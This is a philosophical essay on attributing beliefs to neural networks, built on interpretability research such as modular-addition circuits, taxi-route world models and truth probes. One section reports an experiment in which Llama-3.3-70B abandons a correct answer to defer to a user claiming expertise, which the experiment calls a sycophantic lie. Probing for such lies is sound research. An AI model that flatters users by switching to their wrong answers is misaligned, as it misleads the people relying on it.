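Suppose we swap two neurons in the same layer of the network that outputs whether to pack an umbrella, moving each neuron's connections along with it. The weights are now listed in a different order, but the network computes exactly what it did before. A layer of 100 neurons has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ such orderings. Rescaling the weights often makes no difference either. If a neuron passes on positive totals unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, we can double every weight leading into it and halve every weight leading out without changing the network's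 output.

In these cases we can match every state of one network with a state of the other that has corresponding causes and effects. Whatever fills the role of the rain belief in one network therefore has a counterpart in the other, and the difference is trivial.

A difference between two networks bears on belief when no matching of one network's states to the other's preserves their roles. For example, one network might have a single state that affects many answers, while the other has a separate state for each answer, as in Block's lookup machine. Or one might have a state that tracks some fact about the world while the other has none. Two networks can also use different mechanisms that fit the same role specification, as in Putnam's octopus example.

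### Two ways to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do addition in which totals wrap around after 59. On a clock face, totals wrap around after 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. The networks learned at least two methods of doing this addition.

In the Clock algorithm, the network places the numbers around a circle, 30° apart, with 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°. It adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1.

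The Pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but takes the point halfway between 10 and 3, which lies inside the circle. This midpoint is on a line through the centre at 15°, as are the midpoints of all the other pairs that add up to 1, such as 5 and 8 or 6 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

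This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Zhong and colleagues tested this on a Pizza network that made no mistakes when unrestricted. It got 32.8% of sums right when restricted to a single circle and 91.4% with three.

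A tester who sees only the chosen answers can't distinguish a Clock network from a Pizza network, since both are always right. But each network also scores every possible answer and calculates probabilities from those scores. In a Pizza network, the correct answer's score falls as the two numbers get closer to being opposite, while in a Clock network their distance matters much less. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher number means that distance matters less, Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 for their main Pizza network and 0.85 for their main Clock network. So if behaviour includes the output probabilities, the two networks don't behave alike, and their outputs are a good guide to which algorithm each one uses.

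How much the difference matters also depends on the level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, related to a theorem for identifying a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The networks use a looser method, according to McCracken and colleagues, in which each neuron responds to a set of candidate answers, and groups of neurons with different sets together give the correct answer the highest score.

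If they are right, a Clock network and a Pizza network resemble two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently. Both have states for the two inputs and combine them into a state for the sum. It would be odd to say that two people disagree about 10 + 3 because their brains reach 1 by different routes, and it seems equally odd to say this of the two networks. This looks like ordinary multiple realizability, which functionalists have always accepted.

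### One picture, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe a more troubling pair in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, which studies networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives the coordinates of one pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. The picture therefore records the network's behaviour for every pixel, and one can also draw each neuron's activations as a picture.

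Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing their favourites from 15 candidates. A program then made new candidates by randomly altering and combining the networks behind the chosen images. One line of descent led to an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a standard layered form that performs the same calculation, which is a trivial difference in the sense above. They then gave a network of the same layered design random weights and trained it in the usual way until it drew a skull that looked identical to the original.

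The networks look very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to different features, such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network contains irregular patterns that become symmetric only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call this organisation fractured, because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because those pieces interfere with things that ought to be independent of them.

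They also varied single weights to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight altered how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. Most changes kept the skull symmetric. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull and almost always broke its symmetry. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network only swung the stem from side to side.

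Two tests by Kumar and colleagues make it unlikely that the networks differ only trivially, that is, only because we describe their activations one neuron at a time rather than as combinations of neurons. The first test redescribed each layer by the directions in which its activations vary most, and the result was only slightly tidier. The second changed weights in random directions, which doesn't favour any particular description, and the evolved skull still changed in orderly ways while the trained one still fell apart. These tests don't cover every possible redescription.

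Nobody thinks that a network for drawing skulls has beliefs, but a similar difference would matter in a network that might have them. Much of what the evolved network contains about the skull's shape affects both sides at once, as Anna's belief that it is raining affects many of her answers. In the trained network, largely separate pieces produce the two sides, and one side can change without the other. The closest thing it has to a representation of the symmetry is a collection of pieces that happen to produce matching halves. That collection is a gerrymandered realizer, and it arose through ordinary training.

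Three pictures are a small sample, and an unusual one because people chose the evolved images over many generations and probably favoured features that varied in meaningful ways. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in each of three trials, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but they point out that it may have acquired either one general procedure for counting or just enough separate procedures to cover the cases people try. Their evidence about language models is mostly errors like these, and it is risky to infer a network's internal organisation from its errors.

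### A street map inferred from taxi routes

Two studies of the same model show this risk. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north, north-east, east", and the models learned to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks through the streets.

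All three models did well on ordinary tests. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes between pairs of places that weren't in the training data were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

However, legal moves can be weak evidence. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players take turns dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

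They therefore tested the models' routes in other ways. They generated routes for 6,400 pairs of places and tried to draw a street map that would make all of them possible. The map from the random-walk model had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a check, they added random errors to routes from the real map at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. They also created detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

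| Training routes | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 50% of turns | Detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest after random changes | 96% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 97% | 74% |

A driver who knew the city could handle a detour at one turn in a hundred, so the first two models evidently lacked something that their normal routes had suggested they had. Another test checked whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same corner, with the same destination. This resembles the grouping of coin histories in Godfrey-Smith's vending machine. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1, and the random-walk model scored 0.50. Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was very far from recovering the street map.

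Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the random-walk model and disagreed. They found states for nearly all the intersections and most of the streets connecting them, and evidence that the model uses these states to choose its turns. They argue that the model makes errors because it loses track of its position. On long routes, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the state for another intersection can become stronger. The model may then make a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate in a test with hostile detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Some failures remained, so there may be other causes too.

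Their methods worked much less well on the shortest-route model, recovering which intersection a move leads to in 23.5% of cases, compared with 89.2% for the random-walk model. Vafa and colleagues' verdict may therefore hold for the models that failed after a few detours, but not for the one whose impossible map they published.

Whether a mistake is about the streets or about position matters for attributing beliefs. One taxi driver may make an illegal turn because they believe there is a street where there isn't one. Another may know every street but make the same turn because they have miscounted the corners. Their false beliefs differ, and correcting them takes different information. Vafa and colleagues built their map on the assumption that the model always had its position right, so every mistake about position appeared on the map as a mistake about the streets.

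A better behavioural test might have separated the two explanations. If a model has mistaken one intersection for another, its next few turns should often make sense from the wrong intersection. But some of the failures Beckmann and colleagues found would be hard to recognise this way. In about a quarter of the illegal turns in their main test, the correct intersection still had the strongest signal, and weaker signals from other intersections were enough to cause the error.

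### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has learned the physics behind them. Kepler described orbits accurately as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force proportional to the product of the two bodies' masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted new positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

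They then trained it further to predict forces. After it had seen 1% of the true forces in our solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three didn't include distance. When the search was run on a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions, it found the correct law every time.

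Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The evidence for this seems weaker than the evidence that the model hadn't learned Newton's law. A program that searches for formulas will return one even when the predictions follow no simple rule, and that formula may well vary from sample to sample. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) focuses on why the model failed.

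Unlike the detours, this test changes the weights, so a list of the original model's outputs for every input would not include its answers after further training. An interpretationist could reasonably count those answers as behaviour too, since we often judge whether people understand something by how easily they learn related things. But how a network learns depends on its internal organisation, so two networks with the same outputs could learn differently. Even rescaling a neuron's weights in a way that changes no output can change the effect of further training. Counting learning as behaviour would therefore mean counting some trivial internal differences as behavioural.

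### Whether more behaviour would be enough

Interpretationists can claim several of these results as support. In two cases, examining more of the networks' behaviour revealed the difference. The shortest-route model seemed to know Manhattan's streets until researchers tested it with a few detours, and the Clock and Pizza networks differed in their output probabilities.

Vafa and colleagues based their taxi tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which guarantees that behavior can reveal some internal differences. The theorem concerns automata with no redundant states. For any two states of such an automaton, some sequence of moves is allowed from one and not from the other. So if two street corners differ in where one can go from them, a long enough route will expose a model that treats them as the same. But because the theorem distinguishes states only by what can follow them, it doesn't apply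 to two internal arrangements that allow exactly the same continuations, which are the cases on which interpretationists and representationalists disagree.

None of these studies shows that ordinary training can produce two networks that give identical outputs for every input but differ inside in a way that bears on belief. The skull networks come closest, but training matched their two images very closely, not perfectly, and only on a grid of 256 by 256 pixels. Both networks also accept coordinates between those pixels and beyond the edge of the picture, where they may draw different things. It is easy to build an exact pair by hand, like Chalmers's lazy and laborious programs.

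Two separately trained networks almost never agree to the last decimal place, so some behavioural test can nearly always tell them apart, but that test may not reveal how they differ inside. If two networks produce images of a skull that differ slightly in the shade of one pixel, it is not obvious from that difference which network produces both halves of the skull from shared parts. Changing a few weights and seeing how each image changes makes this clear.

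## Evidence from decoding activations

Neuroscientists can sometimes infer from a brain scan what a person is looking at. Researchers who study neural networks have an easier task because they can record every activation exactly. They train a *probe*, a small separate model, to infer some property from a network's activations. If a probe could detect whether a language model takes a statement to be true, it might show whether a chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake about history believes the mistaken claim.

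### How a truth probe works

To make a truth probe, researchers collect a few thousand statements that they can confidently label as true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia". They run a language model on each statement and record the activations of one layer at the last word, where the calculation can draw on the whole sentence. The simplest kind of probe is *linear*. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

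p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)),

where h is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights and w·h is the total. If a layer had only two activations, 3 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 1 and −2, the total would be 2 and p would be about 0.88. Training adjusts w until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The language model's own weights don't change, and the probe receives only the activations, never the words. Because w defines a direction in the space of possible activations, researchers often call it a truth direction.

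Researchers then have to test the probe on new statements. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, has 4,096 activations for each word or piece of a word. Fitting a linear probe to 4,000 statements means solving 4,000 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which is nearly always possible, even with random labels. Success on the training statements is therefore no better evidence of a belief than the million-item list of states that defined a gerrymandered rain belief. But a probe fitted to random labels would do no better than chance on new statements. If a probe also classifies new statements correctly, the activations for true statements must have something in common, so the realizer can't be a mere list.

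A flexible probe may still score well largely because it has learned the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check for this in "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (2019), using probes for parts of speech. In their *control task*, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Nothing in its training would lead the network to represent these labels, so a probe can match them only by memorizing each word's label. A linear probe and a small neural-network probe both identified about 97% of the real parts of speech. The neural-network probe did almost as well on the random labels, while the linear probe did much worse. Hewitt and Liang recommended judging a probe by the gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones, which they called selectivity.

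Even a highly selective probe shows only that the activations contain some information in an accessible form. A belief also has to affect what the system does, and a network may never use the information a probe finds.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

One of the clearest successes of decoding involves a network trained only on lists of Othello moves, which Goldstein and Levinstein cite as evidence that language models do more than memorize. Othello players trap each other's discs to change their colour, so the colour of a square can depend on many earlier moves. In "Emergent World Representations" (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read off from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, but a nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong. The nonlinear probe's error was 26.2% on the same network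 before training, so the probe wasn't simply working out the board from the moves.

They also changed the activations until the probe decoded a different colour for one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. The network evidently uses these states to predict moves, and this experiment is much stronger evidence of that than the probe's accuracy alone.

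Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then found that the earlier probes had been trained to detect a slightly different concept from the one the network used. In "Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models" (2023), they trained linear probes to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were about 99% accurate.

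The difference follows from a little algebra. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. Suppose a linear probe could detect black discs from m and t by checking whether am + bt + c is positive. The two cases in which the disc is black require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which imply that c is positive. The two cases in which it is white require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which imply that c is negative. Since c can't be both, no linear probe can detect black discs from m and t, but one that detects "mine" only has to read m.

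A researcher who tried only linear probes for black and white would have wrongly concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board. Whether the network represents a disc as black or as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") is less clear, since each fact follows from the other given whose turn it is. "Mine" is the better candidate if we prefer the realizer that is simplest within the network. But that preference again relies on naturalness, and the probe's accuracy doesn't justify it.

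Sometimes no linear probe can separate two concepts. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave language models long sequences of symbols from processes with hidden states that change at random. Linear probes of the activations could decode the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. The paper also compared this result with the rival hypothesis that the activations contain only a forecast of the next symbol.

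Linear probes cannot always distinguish a representation of a cause from a forecast of its effect. Suppose the grass is wet on 90% of mornings after rain and on 20% of other mornings. If Anna's credence that it rained is b, her credence that the grass is wet is 0.2 + 0.7b. Any linear probe that reads one of these numbers can read the other after a change of scale, so its success doesn't establish which of the two the activations represent.

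*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) used similar processes with the language model OLMo-2-1B. A linear probe decoded the ideal observer's probabilities well, but intervening on the activations did not have the expected effect, even when the experiment replaced all of a layer's activations at once. The information the probe found was apparently not what produced the model's predictions.

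### Sentences containing "not"

An Othello board has definite contents that anyone can check. Truth is harder to probe for, because a probe trained on true and false statements may detect something that only happens to accompany truth in those statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell tried to guard against this in "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023). They collected about 6,000 statements on six subjects, including cities, animals and chemical elements. Probes trained on five of the subjects did fairly well when tested on the sixth.

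Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a larger model, and also got mostly good results. They then noticed that the statements contained almost no negations, so they made a new test set of sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the accuracy for scientific facts, where guessing would be right about half the time.

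| Layer | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probes on both the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies. The training data therefore included the unnegated version of every test sentence, but the probes still did little better than guessing.

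A probe that found nothing relevant would be right about half the time. The probes that scored below 50% had therefore probably found something that correlates with truth in ordinary sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. They may have detected whether the things mentioned are associated with each other, as "Earth" and "orbits the sun" are, with or without a "not" between them.

Further training on negations could remove this confusion, but Levinstein and Herrmann list others that are harder to fix. The probe might detect whether a sentence is true and commonly believed, or true and easy to verify online, or either true or asserted in textbooks. To distinguish truth from textbook opinion, researchers would need sentences on which they know the textbooks are wrong. They can find a few, but they can't reliably label sentences about most open questions, such as whether a higher minimum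 wage increases unemployment. These rival properties can leave it ambiguous what a state represents, even after an investigator has found a single simple pattern of activations.

Levinstein and Herrmann also warn against treating the number a probe produces as the model's credence. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions and are very accurate, but they aren't his opinions. Similarly, training rewards a probe for matching the labels, whether or not its output matches the model's credence.

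The warning applies to a recent result. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on a language model that forecasts events, and the probes' forecasts were substantially better calibrated than the model's stated ones. (A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events it rates 70% likely happen, and similarly for other probabilities.) Better calibration alone doesn't show whether the model has better credences than it expresses, as the title suggests, or the probe corrects the model's errors, as the nephew corrects his uncle's.

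### Probes without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a way to avoid labels altogether in "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the logic of truth. A researcher takes a question and makes two versions, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". Exactly one of them is right, so a probe that detects truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1, and it should commit itself to one or the other. Training minimizes a *loss*, a number that measures how far a probe is from meeting these conditions. For one question the loss is

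(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term penalizes inconsistency and the second penalizes indecision. Neither mentions which answer is correct. For the question "Is Paris in France?", four possible probes would get these scores:

| What the probe does | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every answer 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Accepts every answer | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
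| Accepts the correct answer | 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Accepts "Yes" only if the question has an even number of letters | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The question has 15 letters, so the last probe accepts "No". That answer is wrong about Paris, but the probe has zero loss on this question and would on every other. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" (2023) that a probe that follows any yes-or-no feature of questions, however arbitrary, has zero loss. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and all of them give zero loss. The theorem resembles Newman's because in both cases the only requirement is a structure that almost any assignment can supply.

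In practice, the method can't find most features, because a simple probe can't compute them from the activations. It will tend to find the most prominent yes-or-no feature, which might be truth. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies above 80% on many datasets, with an average of 84.8% for their best model but only 62.1% for GPT-J, the model whose design is most like that of today's chatbots. But Farquhar and colleagues showed that making a different feature prominent could change what the method found. When they added an irrelevant word to each film review, "banana" to some and "shed" to others, the probes often sorted the reviews by that word instead of by whether they were favourable.

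Levinstein and Herrmann ran into the same problem without deliberately creating it. On simple statements and their negations, their probes reached losses of 0.013 or less, but accuracies of only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the average probability was 0.968 for ordinary sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly detected the word "not". Burns and colleagues had tried to remove this difference by subtracting the average activation for each type of sentence, but that wasn't enough in this case.

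The loss is also unsuitable for finding credences, because training pushes every answer towards certainty. If a model were 60% confident in "Yes", a probe that matched this confidence by giving 0.6 and 0.4 would have a loss of 0.16, while one that gave 0.99 and 0.01 would have a loss of 0.0001.

### From one truth direction to two

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) returned to labelled statements but chose them more carefully. They used simple, unambiguous sentences about topics such as the locations of cities, in both ordinary and negated forms. One of their probes, which needs hardly any training, uses the difference between the average activations for true and false statements as the truth direction. Directions found with one set of statements often worked on sentences with other topics and structures. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, one of the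 two researchers compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights and reported that the probes generalised better in larger models.

However, they also found cases in which the direction for ordinary statements about cities differed from the direction for negated ones. Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in "Truth Is Universal" (2024). They proposed that a model's activations vary along two directions when it processes true and false statements. A general direction, t_G, separates true from false in all sentences. A polarity direction, t_P, separates them too, but with the opposite sign when the sentence contains a "not". Leaving aside whatever else the activations contain, this gives

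h = τ t_G + τ s t_P,

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one.

This formula explains the scores below 50%. A probe trained only on ordinary sentences will find the sum of the two directions, because the two always vary together in those sentences. Suppose t_G has length 1, t_P has length 2, and they are at right angles. The probe's total for an ordinary sentence is then τ(1 + 4), so true sentences score 5 and false ones −5. For a negated sentence the total is τ(1 − 4), so true sentences score −3 and false ones 3, and the probe gets all of them wrong.

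The remedy is to train on both kinds of sentence and use only t_G. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the resulting classifier, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, distinguished true statements from unambiguous lies with 94% accuracy.

Layer 12 is a special case. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models. In layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%, close to the ratio in the example above. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" ranked nearly all true negated sentences below false ones. In layer 12, the two directions explained about a third each, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues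 conclude that Bürger's pair of directions captures a temporary stage in the model's computation. That would make the early direction a poor candidate for belief, since the model hasn't yet accounted for the "not".

The probes' success also depended on how much work it takes to tell whether a statement is true. Probes for simple facts were almost perfect from the early or middle layers onwards. Probes for sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", or for claims about how many cities on a list are in Germany, succeeded only in later layers, and their directions were less stable from one layer to the next. Asking the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the directions. A single truth direction would be the same in all these conditions, but these results suggest that a model's states for truth depend on the layer, the task and the instructions.

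### One general direction or many specific ones

Other recent papers disagree about how general these directions are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task generally failed on others, and that the directions for different tasks were at right angles. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that in capable models, probes trained on simple statements also worked well on logical combinations of statements and on question answering. These results may be compatible, since a probe can fail in a new domain even when the activations contain a direction that works in both. In the example with negated sentences, the activations contained t_G, but a probe trained only on ordinary sentences couldn't isolate it.

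Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that activations contain both general truth directions and directions specific to one domain. They wrote statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. They found a direction that separated true statements from false ones in every domain, removed it from the activations and searched again. The first five directions they found this way were at right angles to one another, and each separated true from false fairly well across all the domains. After removing four general directions, they could still find others that separated true from false in one domain but performed close to chance in the rest.

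This is a concrete case of one system containing several candidates. In Lewis's terms, each direction is a possible referent for "what the model takes to be true", and removing one leaves the others in place. Unlike the rows of the Coke table, the directions are all simple patterns that anyone can find again, so requiring the referent to be natural does little to settle which one it is.

Ying and colleagues also tested a case close to the chatbot that agrees with its user's mistake. They asked Llama-3.3-70B science questions, then asked again with a note in which a user claimed relevant expertise and favoured a certain answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on ordinary truths and falsehoods barely detected these lies, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every honest answer ranks above every lie. A probe trained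 on all the domains together did well.

Ying and colleagues think the score is low because the model represents sycophantic lies differently from other falsehoods. They note that the same kind of probe worked better on the model before its training as a chatbot (0.74, against 0.62 afterwards). But the model may instead have changed its mind, as a person might well do after hearing a mathematician disagree. The label "lie" assumes that the model still believed its first answer. If it didn't, a probe for belief should not have flagged the new one. The successful probe doesn't settle this, because it was trained on the same labels and may detect deference to the user, whether or not the model was persuaded. A model might also accept the user's answer for the purposes of the conversation without believing it.

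### Four criteria for a belief

If accuracy isn't enough, researchers need more criteria. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the general strategy of taking a candidate state inside a network and exploring how far it performs the typical functions of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each requirement to some degree, and they think the more fully it does so, the more useful it is to call the state a belief.

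*Accuracy* requires that the decoded states mostly match the truth on questions whose answers the model should know. This excludes groupings that have nothing to do with the world, such as one based on the number of letters in a question, but it doesn't exclude the grouping "true and commonly believed". The accuracy requirement is largely a convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that philosophers might prefer to ask only whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence, which is closer to Lewis's principle of charity, but they think reasonableness is much harder to test. A model trained entirely on false statements would fail the accuracy requirement, but it would be strange to conclude that it had no beliefs.

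*Coherence* requires the states to respect logic and to survive rewording. If a method finds that a model believes Paris is in France, it shouldn't also find that the model believes the negation. This excludes the states that Azaria and Mitchell's probes found. Applying the requirement to conjunctions excludes more. Suppose 60% of people believe A and 60% believe B, but only 20% believe both. "Most people believe it" is then true of A and of B but not of "A and B", so that property isn't coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein nevertheless list "believed by most Westerners" among the properties that pass, so they must have a looser test in mind. Even the strictest test would allow "true in world w", where w is a consistent alternative world in which Paris is in Italy.

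Coherence is more plausibly a condition on belief than accuracy is. Lewis and Donald Davidson both thought that nobody could interpret a thoroughly incoherent subject as believing anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) concludes that coherence norms apply to some language models but not to others. It considers two objections to applying them at all: models learn from text that contradicts itself, and they assign probabilities to words, not propositions. The first objection seems weak, since people also grow up hearing contradictory claims. The paper answers the second by proposing an account of credence based on a model's next-word probabilities, rather than on the states that a probe finds.

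*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across topics. If a network represented truth about cities along one direction and truth about numbers along another, an investigator could still define belief as "the first direction for cities, the second for numbers". Uniformity rules out this kind of patchwork, the closest thing in this research to a gerrymandered realizer. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic. They say that a very uneven representation would be hard for people to find and work with, and that what counts as uniform will change as techniques improve.

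However, the convenience may reflect a condition on belief. Beliefs about different subjects combine, as when Anna uses a belief about where a museum is and a belief about train times in one plan. The patchwork therefore functions as a unit if the network's later layers can read both directions and put the results together, however untidy it looks from outside. Lewis's calculators work in a similar way, with a switch that determines which register holds the carried number. If the later layers can't combine what the two directions encode, the patchwork is a unit only by the investigator's definition.

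The *use* condition requires the model to use the states as beliefs in producing its output. It excludes information that a probe can read but the network doesn't use, such as the probabilities in OLMo-2-1B or the stored list of inputs in Chalmers's lazy program. For a functionalist, this is a condition on belief because producing action is part of belief's functional role.

Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that has to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to take out in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then chooses the newspaper, that is evidence that the model uses that state. Most actual experiments have been narrower. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true, changed its activations along their truth direction, and measured the effect on the probabilities of the words "True"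 and "False", but a state could affect those probabilities without affecting anything else the model does. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang (2025) provides a somewhat broader test, in which pushing a model's activations towards treating its own answer as wrong made it more likely to check the answer and take it back.

It is difficult to devise a general test of whether a model uses the information decoded from its activations, because a belief's effects depend on the system's goals. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model whose goal is to deceive needs true beliefs as much as one whose goal is to inform, but will use them differently. Probing has so far concentrated on truth, so it offers little help in identifying a model's goals.

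Responding to evidence is part of the role of belief, but none of the four requirements directly mentions it. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss how a model's beliefs should change during a conversation but leave the question open. In one of the few relevant experiments, cited by Poulis and colleagues, Schouten and colleagues found that adding a premise before a statement could shift a probe's output for that statement. A fuller test would check whether the output shifts in the right direction and by a reasonable amount, which would help to distinguish a belief about the statement from mere familiarity with its words.

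Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four requirements. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) and on single attention heads (which carry information from earlier words to later ones). Large models did well on accuracy, but coherence was only moderate. Steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Training on diverse data produced directions that were consistent across domains, which is evidence of uniformity. The results were especially encouraging for attention heads. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) also found that probes on attention heads consistently outperformed probes on whole layers.

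Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism. Their evidence is the best from decoding so far, because it combines accuracy with a test of whether the model uses what the probe finds. The moderate coherence is a weakness, though, because incoherence revealed the flaws in earlier probes.

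A single state must also meet all four requirements, and Ying and colleagues' experiments suggest that this may be the hardest condition to satisfy. Steering along domain-specific directions made their model more confident in correct answers, but steering along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The direction that best satisfied uniformity was therefore a poor candidate for satisfying use. Mendozza and Søgaard's steering results would count against this conclusion if they hold for the directions that came from diverse data. Otherwise, an investigator who found that a model met both the uniformity and use requirements might be describing two different states, neither of which fills the whole role of belief.

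## Evidence from changing activations

A probe can find information about the weather in a model's activations even if the model never uses it. Similarly, a barometer's needle carries information about the weather, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. To find out whether the model uses this information, an investigator can change those activations while the model processes an input and see whether its answer changes.

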